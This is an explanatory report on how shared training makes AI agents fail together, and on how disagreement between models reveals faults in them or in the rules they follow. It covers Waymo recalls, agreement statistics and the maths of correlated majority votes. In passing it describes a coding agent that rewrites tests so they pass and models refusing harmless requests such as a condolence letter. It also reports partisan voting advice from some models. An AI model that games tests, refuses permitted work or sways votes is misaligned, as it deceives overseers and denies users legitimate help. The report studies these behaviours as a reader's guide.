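# How shared training spreads errors across AI agents, and what their disagreements reveal

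## Agents, shared training and the comparison of their answers

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions towards a goal. Companies run many agents at once, and some use one agent to check another's work. The agents are often copies of a single model, or different models that developers trained on much the same data. Shared training is convenient because one correction can improve every copy, but one fault can also reach every copy. When it does, the agents agree on a wrong answer, and someone who sees only their answers can't tell that it is wrong. The practical question is when agreement is evidence that the agents are right.

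Waymo's driverless taxis, which run on common driving software, give a well-documented example of a shared error. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup that was being towed backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the car's lane. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had a rider and nobody was hurt, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo reported that its software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way, and that all 444 vehicles listed had the defect. The company updated the whole fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

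The second car met the same truck with the same software and made the same mistake, as any other car in the fleet probably would have. It therefore provided no check on the first. Waymo did not say whether the bad prediction came from a trained model or from hand-written code, so this is strictly a case of shared software, but agents with the same training can fail in the same way.

An update can also introduce a fault across a whole fleet. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covered 3,067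 vehicles, again with 100% affected, and listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025.

It is still unclear whether that fix was enough. A year later NHTSA began a review because most of the violations had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. At least one of the later incidents also involved a human error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and then sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No",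 and the car drove past. Failures that look identical to an observer can have different causes, and a software update may fix only some of them.

The number of cars that a single fault can affect has grown with the fleet. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covered 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. The company had no finished software remedy, so it restricted where and when the cars could drive. In November 2026 it issued two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gave the number of vehicles as 4,488, about ten times as many as in the towed pickup case. According to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026),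 Waymo had an update in place for the hand signals but was still working on the freeway problem, and had taken its cars off US freeways in the meantime.

### Agents and multi-agent systems

Most agents in current research are built on language models, which are neural networks that produce text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define such an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, uses a tool to act on its surroundings, observes the result and repeats. For example, a coding agent may read an error message, edit a file, run the program and read the next error message. Ordinary software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Self-driving cars also use this kind of loop, but for a much narrower range of tasks.

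The model's context is the input it has at any moment: its instructions (the prompt), the conversation so far, and whatever its tools have returned. One design can run as many copies, and each copy, or instance, has its own context and behaves as a separate agent.

A multi-agent system contains more than one agent, and the agents can affect what the others do or know. They may send each other messages, hand over work, check each other's answers, or write to the same files. Two robotaxis on one road loosely qualify because they share an environment. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that deliberately connected their agents, except in coding, where products already had one agent split up a task and start several worker agents on the parts in parallel.

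### How a model gets its training

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Training a language model usually involves three stages, although developers repeat and mix them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program scores each prediction with a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over a vast number of tokens. Developers call the result a base model. It has absorbed many facts, styles and errors from its text, and it continues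 a passage fluently, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of material. In the simplest form, the material is a set of requests paired with good answers, and the program applies the same loss to the answers. People write some of these examples, and other models write many of them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the model that produces the outputs is called the teacher.

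In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from worked answers. A grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training program changes the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The aim is to maximize the expected reward across all the tasks. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct. Reid and colleagues attribute much of agents' recent skill to training with rewards that a program can verify. Training uses only the score, not the developer's intentions, so if the grader gives high marks to something the developer did not want, the model learns it.

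A model's training curriculum consists of the tasks and examples it is trained on, the order in which they are presented, and the rewards attached to them. (In machine-learning papers on "curriculum learning", the term often refers only to the order, typically from easy to hard.) Two models trained on the same examples can still have different curricula if the examples were presented in a different order or the answers were scored by a different grader.

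### How much two agents can share

The closest case is two instances of one model with the same instructions. Their weights are identical, so any difference between them comes from their contexts or from chance, because a language model normally draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. A company may instead give the instances different roles, such as writing a plan and criticising it. The critic still has the same gaps in what it learnt from training as the planner, even though their roles can make them look like colleagues with separate minds.

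Models fine-tuned from the same base are a step further apart. A bank and a hospital might each fine-tune the same base model on their own documents. The two models will differ in manner and specialist knowledge, but both start from what the base model learned in pretraining, and a short round of fine-tuning may leave much of that unchanged.

Models with separate pretraining, often from rival companies, share no weights, but they may still have been trained on many of the same web pages, on outputs from the same teacher model, or with rewards from the same grader. This overlap is the hardest to see from outside, because a buyer who picks models from two suppliers has no simple way to compare how they were trained.

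A monoculture is a state in which many agents or decision-makers rely on one model, or on models built from the same components. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of genetically similar plants. Reid and colleagues count agents as a model monoculture when they share a base model, a training heritage or a prompt, so a shared prompt can be enough. The agents don't have to be exact copies. Waymo's flooding recall, for example, covered two generations of its driving system.

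### One error, separate errors and a shared error

Suppose a company gives five agents the same four invoices, in the same words, and asks each for the amount due. A scenario is a fixed situation like this one, given to several agents so that their responses can be compared. The figures below are invented.

| Invoice | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E | Correct amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
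| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 340 | 340 | 304 | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| 3 | 57 | 70 | 85 | 750 | 78 | 75 |
| 4 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 200 |

On invoice 2, only agent C makes a mistake, swapping two digits. On invoice 3, all five agents independently make different mistakes. On invoice 4, all five make the same mistake, adding 10% tax to a sum that already included it.

The company does not have the last column. On invoice 2, it sees that one answer differs from the rest and has a reason to look again. On invoice 3, it sees five different totals. Only one total can be correct, so at least four are wrong, but the company cannot tell which four or whether the fifth is right. Invoice 4 looks to the company exactly like invoice 1, because all five agents give the same total and nothing in the comparison suggests a problem.

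The mistake on invoice 4 is a shared error, which is the same mistake made by several agents on the same scenario. Error correlation is measured over many scenarios. It is the degree to which agents fail on the same cases more often than independent agents of equal accuracy would. Agents can have correlated errors without always giving the same wrong answer. Independent agents sometimes give the same wrong answer by chance, especially on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

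An outlier is an agent or a single response that departs from what most of the compared agents do. Agent C is an outlier on invoice 2. C is wrong there, but an outlier can also be right. If agent E alone had noticed on invoice 4 that the price included tax, E would have been the outlier and the only agent with the right amount. In a similar case in Austin, four other vehicles drove past the school bus while the Waymo car waited for it, according to the NTSB. The Waymo car was the outlier, and it was obeying the law until the remote assistant's answer led it to pass the bus too.

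The company needs a check from outside the group to catch the mistake on invoice 4, just as the pickup truck provided an outside check in Phoenix. The company could use the supplier's own ledger or an agent that learnt bookkeeping from other material.

### Mistakes and misalignment

The agents with the tax problem were trying to do what the company wanted, but they made an error of fact or skill. The prediction about the towed pickup was the same kind of error. Misalignment, by contrast, is a tendency to pursue aims, or follow rules, other than those the developers or users intended. For example, a coding agent that was rewarded in training when its programs passed their tests may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to rewrite the tests so that anything passes. Rewriting the tests earns the same reward and requires, if anything, more skill, so an agent that does this has not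 misunderstood how programs work.

Errors of skill and unwanted priorities are not always easy to tell apart. The school-bus fault began with a bad prediction, which is an error of skill, but the car drove on because its software ranked keeping out of the bus's way above standing still. Waymo described its remedy as a change to that ranking. The feature had been in the software before August 2025 without causing this behaviour, so an unwanted priority can go unnoticed until something else changes.

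Models can share both factual errors and misalignment because a model's knowledge and tendencies are held in the same weights and come from the same examples and rewards. Copying the weights copies both, and a grader that fails to detect rewritten tests will reward that trick in every model trained against it. An outside answer key will usually reveal a factual error. Misalignment is harder to test for this way, because an agent may give the expected answer when asked but act differently.

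## How agents disagree on identical scenarios

Unlike the invoices in the previous section, which had correct totals that the company couldn't see, many decisions that companies hand to agents have no correct answer on record. Suppose a customer asks for a refund two days after the deadline because she was in hospital, and the written policy says only that staff should be fair. Five agents may reach three different decisions. Nobody can mark these right or wrong, but an observer can still measure how far they differ, and the pattern often reveals something about the agents or the policy.

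### Running a comparison

The tester gives every agent the scenario in the same words, ideally with the same instructions and tools. Each agent answers it several times, always in a fresh context, because a model's answer can vary by chance.

The answers then need to be coded, or sorted from free text into a few categories such as "refund", "refuse" and "ask a manager". In large studies another model often does the sorting, which can itself create disagreement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a check of 100 pieces of free-form moral advice. Human agreement was 66.1% with five categories of blame and 88.7% when the only choice was whether the narrator was at fault. The sample overrepresented ambiguous cases, but some apparent disagreement between agents will always come from the categories.

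### Three measures

The table gives invented results for five agents that each decided four refund requests once.

| Request | Refund | Refuse | Ask a manager | Pairs of agents that agree | Entropy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 10 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.96 |

The disagreement rate is the share of pairs that gave different answers. Five agents form ten pairs, so there are 40 pairs over the four requests. Of these, 12 disagree, so the rate is 30%.

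Entropy measures how widely the answers to one scenario spread over the categories. If *p* is the share of answers in a category, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all categories. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of categories puts it on a scale from 0, when all answers are the same, to 1, when they spread evenly. On request 2 the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50, and dividing by ln 3 gives 0.46.

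Some agreement is luck, since even agents that picked answers blindly would sometimes match. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when there are several raters:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the observed share of agreeing pairs, 0.70. *P*ₑ is the share expected if agents answered at random in the same overall proportions. In the table, 55% of all answers are "refund", 40% "refuse" and 5% "ask a manager", so *P*ₑ = 0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05² = 0.465. Kappa is then 0.235 / 0.535, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, another common score, has much the same meaning and can also be calculated when some answers are missing.

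Kappa can be alarmingly low when one answer dominates, even if most pairs of agents agree. If the five agents refuse almost everything, and a single agent dissents on a quarter of the requests, 90% of pairs still agree. But chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. The raw agreement rate is therefore worth reporting as well.

### Variation within one agent and between agents

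Suppose agents A and B each decide the hospital patient's request ten times, and the twenty answers split evenly between "refund" and "refuse". Each agent may have given five of each answer, or A may have granted the refund every time and B refused it every time. The pooled answers are the same in both cases, but in the second case the outcome depends entirely on which agent handles the request.

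Entropy can separate the two cases. *CUSP* (2026), a proposal for combining the opinions of several models, uses an exact identity:

entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within agents + divergence between agents

The last term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero only when the probability of each answer is the same for every agent. A divergence of zero doesn't mean the agents are accurate, and invoice 4 is an example. With two categories, the pooled entropy is 1 in both cases. All of it lies within the agents in the first case and between them in the second. If A grants the refund nine times in ten and B once in ten, the entropy within each agent is 0.47, and the remaining 0.53 lies between them.

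Too few runs can make identical agents look different. If an agent's true refund rate is *p*, its observed rate over *n* runs has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an agent that refunds half the time, this is 29 percentage points with three runs and 5 points with a hundred. A tester can subtract the variance expected from sampling and treat the rest as real differences between agents.

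Models disagree with one another more than chance explains. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Over three runs, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 3.9% of the disputes, and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4%. Two different models disagreed on 29% on average. Three verdicts are less likely to match than two, so these figures understate how much more often models disagree with each other than with themselves.

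### Where the differences come from

Chance affects some models' behavior more than others', and its effect depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put seven models in the role of a trading agent with tempting inside information and ran the scenario 300 times at each of eleven temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at temperature 0.6, while Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 stayed at or near zero throughout. DeepSeek and Claude would have seemed fairly similar if tested only at temperature 0.

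Wording and context can change an answer even when the facts stay the same. In the Reddit study, trivial edits such as changing the weather altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the unedited prompt would. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8%. Edits and retellings were more likely to change a verdict if the model's verdict on that dispute also varied between identical runs.

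The form of the answer also affects verdicts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers ten models and 18 dilemmas. Changing the form of the question moved the models' positions by 0.10 to 0.21 on a graded scale from −1 to +1, but effects on yes-or-no answers reached 0.9. Two agents with similar views can therefore give opposite verdicts. Language matters as well. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compares English and Chinese, and attributes about twice as large a shift in moral verdicts to the language a model reasons in as to the language of the question.

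Models with different training can disagree even when they apply the same written principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports a test in which models judged which of two responses each principle favoured. A single model agreed with itself on 80.5% of the choices over repeated runs, while different models agreed with each other on 72.2%. Changing the model therefore added about eight percentage points of disagreement to the roughly twenty found between runs of a single model.

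Agents may also disagree because the instructions are unclear. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) describes a panel of nine models that scored political groups on a scale from −10, for revolutionaries, to +10, for supporters of "the regime". Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian armed group that overthrew Bashar al-Assad and then took power, got −9 or −10 from five models and between +7 and +8 from the other four. The models agreed about the group's history, but some took "the regime" to mean Assad's government and others took it to mean the new one. Three language models then independently classified the 22 widest disagreements on this scale and attributed 64% to differences of interpretation like this one.

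### Requests that set two values against each other

Rules that are clear individually can also conflict in a particular case. Some AI companies write a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave, and use it to decide which responses to reward in training. Under OpenAI's specification, for instance, models should assume that users have good intentions and also withhold dangerous information. These rules can conflict when a user asks about a hazardous experiment. If the specification does not resolve the conflict, training may reward different answers on different occasions, and each model may learn its own way of answering.

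To find such conflicts, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a user's request that forced a choice between the two values, and then two more versions, each leaning towards one of the values. In one request, which set "task adherence" against "business optimization", the user wanted a paragraph for the board promising that a move to the cloud would halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers used three models to write the requests so that the style would vary. This produced more than 410,000 requests, of which about 300,000 were distinct enough that they were likely to draw different responses.

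Twelve models answered:

- five of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 3 and 4, and Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4
- OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro
- xAI's Grok 4

Claude 4 Opus wrote seven sample strategies for each value, ranging from extreme opposition (0) to extreme favour (6), and a model then matched each response to the nearest strategy. For each request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each of the two values and used the larger one as the disagreement score. They counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, the standard deviation is 1.5 if six models score 1 and six score 4. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, so a high score means that at least two models are at least three points apart.

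At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the panel was divided on more than 70,000. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so these figures do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

The next step compared disagreement with gaps in the written rules. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether responses from the five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. A response failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

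| Outcome for the five OpenAI models | 1,000 random requests | 1,000 requests with high disagreement among these models |
|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The rise in the middle row is partly automatic, since five very different responses have more chances to break a rule. The last row is better evidence of a fault in the rules, because a wide variety of responses should usually include at least one that complies if the specification is clear and consistent. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the requests by disagreement score, all five responses failed on 0.7% of requests in the lowest range and 9.7% in the highest.

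Even in that highest range, at least one response passed on about nine requests in ten. High disagreement is a useful guide to where the rules may need work, but most individual cases don't show a contradiction. The count also depends heavily on the judges. If one objection is enough to fail a response, the share of requests on which every response failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Across 5,000 responses, the three judges had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42, and o3 judged some of its own responses. In one case, a model explained in general terms how a bank assesses loans. Claude 4 Sonnet passed the response because it was educational, while o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

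The rules sometimes allow several responses. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build weapons for self-defence, and all passed, although only some suggested safe alternatives. A search for disagreement could also miss problems when the models respond alike. It would have missed a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which every OpenAI model refused to write. Those refusals arguably broke the specification's statement that no topic is off limits.

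### The outliers in the twelve-model study

Zhang and colleagues called a response an outlier if it differed by at least four points from the responses of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers. Grok 4 tended to do things that other models would not, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused requests that others treated as harmless. The table lists the published examples.

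| Model | Outlier responses |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris; wrote an unrestrained comedy routine about suicide; gave exact orders for investing $20,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wrote the comedy routine; gave investment orders |
| GPT-4.1 | Told the voter to choose Joe Biden |
| o4-mini | Gave investment orders |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Declined to write a comforting letter in the voice of the user's late father; withheld simple code because it was for homework |
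| Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet | Declined to write the letter |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus | Withheld the homework code |

The researchers considered the voting advice clearly misaligned and the Claude refusals possibly overcautious. It is debatable whether the letter was a kindness or a risk to a grieving person, even though only three models declined to write it.

The make-up of the panel also affected which models could count as outliers. Ten of the twelve models came from two companies. If all five Claude models had given the same unusual answer, each would have differed from only seven others, and none would have counted as an outlier. Grok 4 had no related models on the panel that might have shared its unusual answers. The scoring also used only one response from each model to each request, so any single outlier may have been due to chance, although chance is a poor explanation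 for a pattern over thousands of requests.

Some differences came from outside the models' training. Claude 4 Opus refused a request for a synthetic biology study plan, while Claude 4 Sonnet answered it. Zhang and colleagues attributed the refusal to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had placed around Opus.

### When models converge

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found much more uniformity on requests with many good answers and no built-in conflict. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chat logs and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. They compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging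 between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The 1,250 responses formed two visible groups on a two-dimensional plot, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and disputed the description of two groups. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets. In the responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 models, rivers accounted for 90.2% and weaving for 3.3%. One metaphor dominated, followed by a long tail of rare ones, so the models converged on this request, if anything, more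 strongly than two groups would imply. But time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline for the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues had used unrelated responses, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will score well above that. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river.

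The two large studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues designed requests to divide the models and then focused on those that did, while Jiang and colleagues chose requests that didn't force a choice. The studies also compared answers differently. An embedding-based measure would probably rate two pieces of advice to vote for rival candidates as very similar, since they share nearly all their words. A disagreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the scenarios and compared the answers.

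### Moral scenarios in 2026

More recent models agree on most moral questions but divide sharply on a minority. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on 100 scenarios, three times each. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.78 overall. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, alpha was 0.08, barely above chance, but it was bound to be low because those scenarios were selected for disagreement.

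On the 21 disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed. A four-to-one split leaves six agreeing pairs and a three-to-two split leaves four, so in about 15 of the scenarios, one model probably differed from the other four. When the models reasoned before answering, the average rose to 6.7 pairs. This was a small study by one independent researcher, and the effect of reasoning was not statistically significant after he corrected for the number of tests he ran.

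Models can agree with each other and still differ from people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral grounds that models and human annotators chose for their verdicts. The leading models resembled one another more than they resembled the humans, especially when picking the duties at stake.

### What a disagreement can mean

A disagreement may point to a faulty agent, an unclear rule, or a question with several defensible answers. One way to tell these apart is to settle the open point in the scenario and run it again, as Libert and colleagues did with nine models. In one of their scenarios, a customer of a financial service asks how the company uses personal data. The agent has the answer, but its instructions are to be helpful and also to send people to the online privacy policy where possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed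 the instruction to hold back in 85% to 90% of runs. Both approaches are defensible, and both models applied theirs consistently. Six of the nine models each gave the answer in roughly half of their runs.

The researchers then added facts that left only one reasonable choice. In one version, the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer was happy to read the policy online. GPT-5.4, which had been erratic in the original scenario because the instructions were ambiguous, made the right choice in every clarified run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been consistent in the original scenario, but it sometimes insisted on giving the faulty information despite the warning, a fault the original scenario had not revealed.

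The pattern of disagreements over many scenarios can also suggest where a problem lies. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes models that used a long written rulebook to flag harmful conversations. In 93% of its disagreements with the much larger Opus 4.6, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano flagged too much, because it matched harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions that followed them. Such one-sided errors suggest a problem with that agent. By contrast, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 191 disagreements that clustered around particular gaps in the rulebook. More than 20 of them arose where a rule about slurs conflicted with an exemption for education.

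A company could use such clusters to find the rules that need rewriting. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores a rule's ambiguity by the entropy of a panel of language models' judgments about it. The score will be too low if the models learned the same reading of an ambiguous rule. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives a similar warning about models with similar training data, and adds that disagreement does not necessarily indicate uncertainty when a question has several correct answers. If the policy permits either decision on the hospital patient's refund, more runs or more models will not settle it, and the company has to choose one and write it down.

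## What agreement is worth when errors are correlated

When a question does have a correct answer, a second agent is a useful check only if it tends to go wrong on different cases from the first. Suppose two bookkeeping agents each get 5% of invoices wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of invoices (0.05 × 0.05). If they always get the same invoices wrong, both are wrong on 5%, and the second agent's agreement adds nothing. Most pairs of agents fall in between.

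### The effective number of agents

For each scenario, score an agent 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If two agents have the same error rate *p*, the correlation between their scores is

ρ = (*P*(both wrong) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The correlation between two agents' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the agents always fail together. If each agent is wrong on 5% of invoices, a correlation of 0.1 means that both are wrong on 0.725% of invoices, nearly three times as many as if their errors were independent.

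Now take *n* agents and look at the share of them that is wrong on each scenario. With independent errors, this share has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so it becomes steadier as the group grows. Correlation adds a term ρ*p*(1 − *p*) for every ordered pair of agents, and there are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, the variance is then

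variance of the share = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

A group of *m* independent agents would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Dividing the top and bottom by *n* gives 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). As *n* grows, (1 − ρ)/*n* approaches zero, so the effective number can approach 1/ρ but never exceed it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of models that act as judges.

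| Agents | Effective number at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

When the correlation between agents' errors is 0.4, expanding a panel from 11 agents to 1,000 adds the equivalent of about a third of an independent agent.

### A majority vote of eleven agents

Suppose eleven agents vote on each invoice, and each errs 5% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least six of them are wrong. With independent errors, the probability is

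*P*(independent) = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(11 − *k*), for *k* from 6 to 11

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of eleven. The sum is about 0.0000058, or roughly 6 failures in a million.

The correlation ρ is not enough on its own to work out the error with correlated agents, because it describes pairs, while the vote depends on how often six or more fail together. The simplest assumption is that on a fraction ρ of cases all the agents in effect share one attempt, and are right or wrong together, while on the rest they are independent. Every pair then has correlation ρ, and

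system error = ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*P*(independent)

At ρ = 0.1 this is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0000058, or about 5 failures in a thousand, more than 800 times the independent rate. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which doesn't contain *n*, so adding agents barely lowers the rate.

Other assumptions give somewhat different answers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a smoother model, in which each agent's result depends partly on a random factor shared by all agents and partly on a random factor of its own. With the same error rate and the same correlation between pairs, eleven agents again fail about 5 times in a thousand. As more agents are added, the rate levels off at about 1.5 in a thousand, whereas under the simpler assumption it never drops below 5.

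The effective number, 5.5 in this case, matches only the variance of the vote, so it is a poor guide to rare failures. If we treated the group as five independent voters, we would expect it to fail only about once in a thousand cases. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers another shortcut, replacing the vote count with a bell curve of the same variance, which here would predict less than one failure in a million.

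The formula also shows how reliable a unanimous vote is. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, so that agents that are all wrong must give the same answer. At ρ = 0.1, all eleven agents are right on about 61% of cases and all wrong on 0.5%. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong about 0.8% of the time, compared with 5% for a single agent. If errors were independent, a unanimous mistake would practically never happen. Nearly all of this system's failures are unanimous, because six or more agents are seldom wrong unless all eleven are. A company that reviewed only the split votes would therefore miss almost all the errors.

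### A claim to tolerate almost any correlation

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that gives each small task to several agents and takes the majority answer. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. The paper gives the same formula for correlated errors, then concludes that eleven agents with a 5% error rate could meet the standard at a correlation of up to about 0.99.

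Putting 0.99 into the formula gives 0.99 × 0.05, plus a negligible second term, which is an error of 4.95%. Eleven agents would be practically no better than one, and the error would be more than 14,000 times the target. The mistake is in the algebra. If *T* is the target, the formula meets it when

ρ ≤ (*T* − *P*(independent)) / (*p* − *P*(independent))

The published limit has *p* − *T* in the numerator instead, which makes it exactly one minus the correct value. For eleven agents, no positive correlation is acceptable, since even independent agents fail about 5.8 times in a million. For thirteen agents, the highest acceptable correlation is about 0.00005.

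Patel and colleagues measured much higher correlations than that: 0.42 between samples of one model, 0.18 with more randomness in the sampling, and 0.08 between models from different families. At 0.08 the formula predicts about 4,000 failures per million, yet they report 3.4. Their system starts with five agents and adds more, up to thirteen, when the vote is contested. This doesn't help with a shared error, because the vote isn't contested when the agents agree. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that every agent has.

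### Three measures of shared errors

Researchers have several ways to measure how much two models' errors overlap. Suppose agents A and B answer 100 questions with four options each. A gets 90 right and B gets 80. Both are right on 78 questions and both are wrong on 8. On 6 of those 8, they choose the same wrong option.

The simplest measure is how often the two agents give the same answer when both are wrong, which is 6 times out of 8, or 75%. If each agent picked at random among the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. But some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, so even unrelated agents would probably match more often than that.

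Error consistency asks how often two agents are right or wrong together, compared with independent agents of the same accuracy. A and B are both right or both wrong on 86% of questions. Independent agents would be so on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The score is the kappa from the previous section, with these two figures as the observed and expected agreement, so it compares correctness and not the answers themselves:

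κ = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46

When two agents are equally accurate, this kappa equals ρ. But it doesn't account for which mistake each agent made, so it would treat invoice 3, where five agents gave five different wrong totals, the same as invoice 4, where they all gave the same wrong total.

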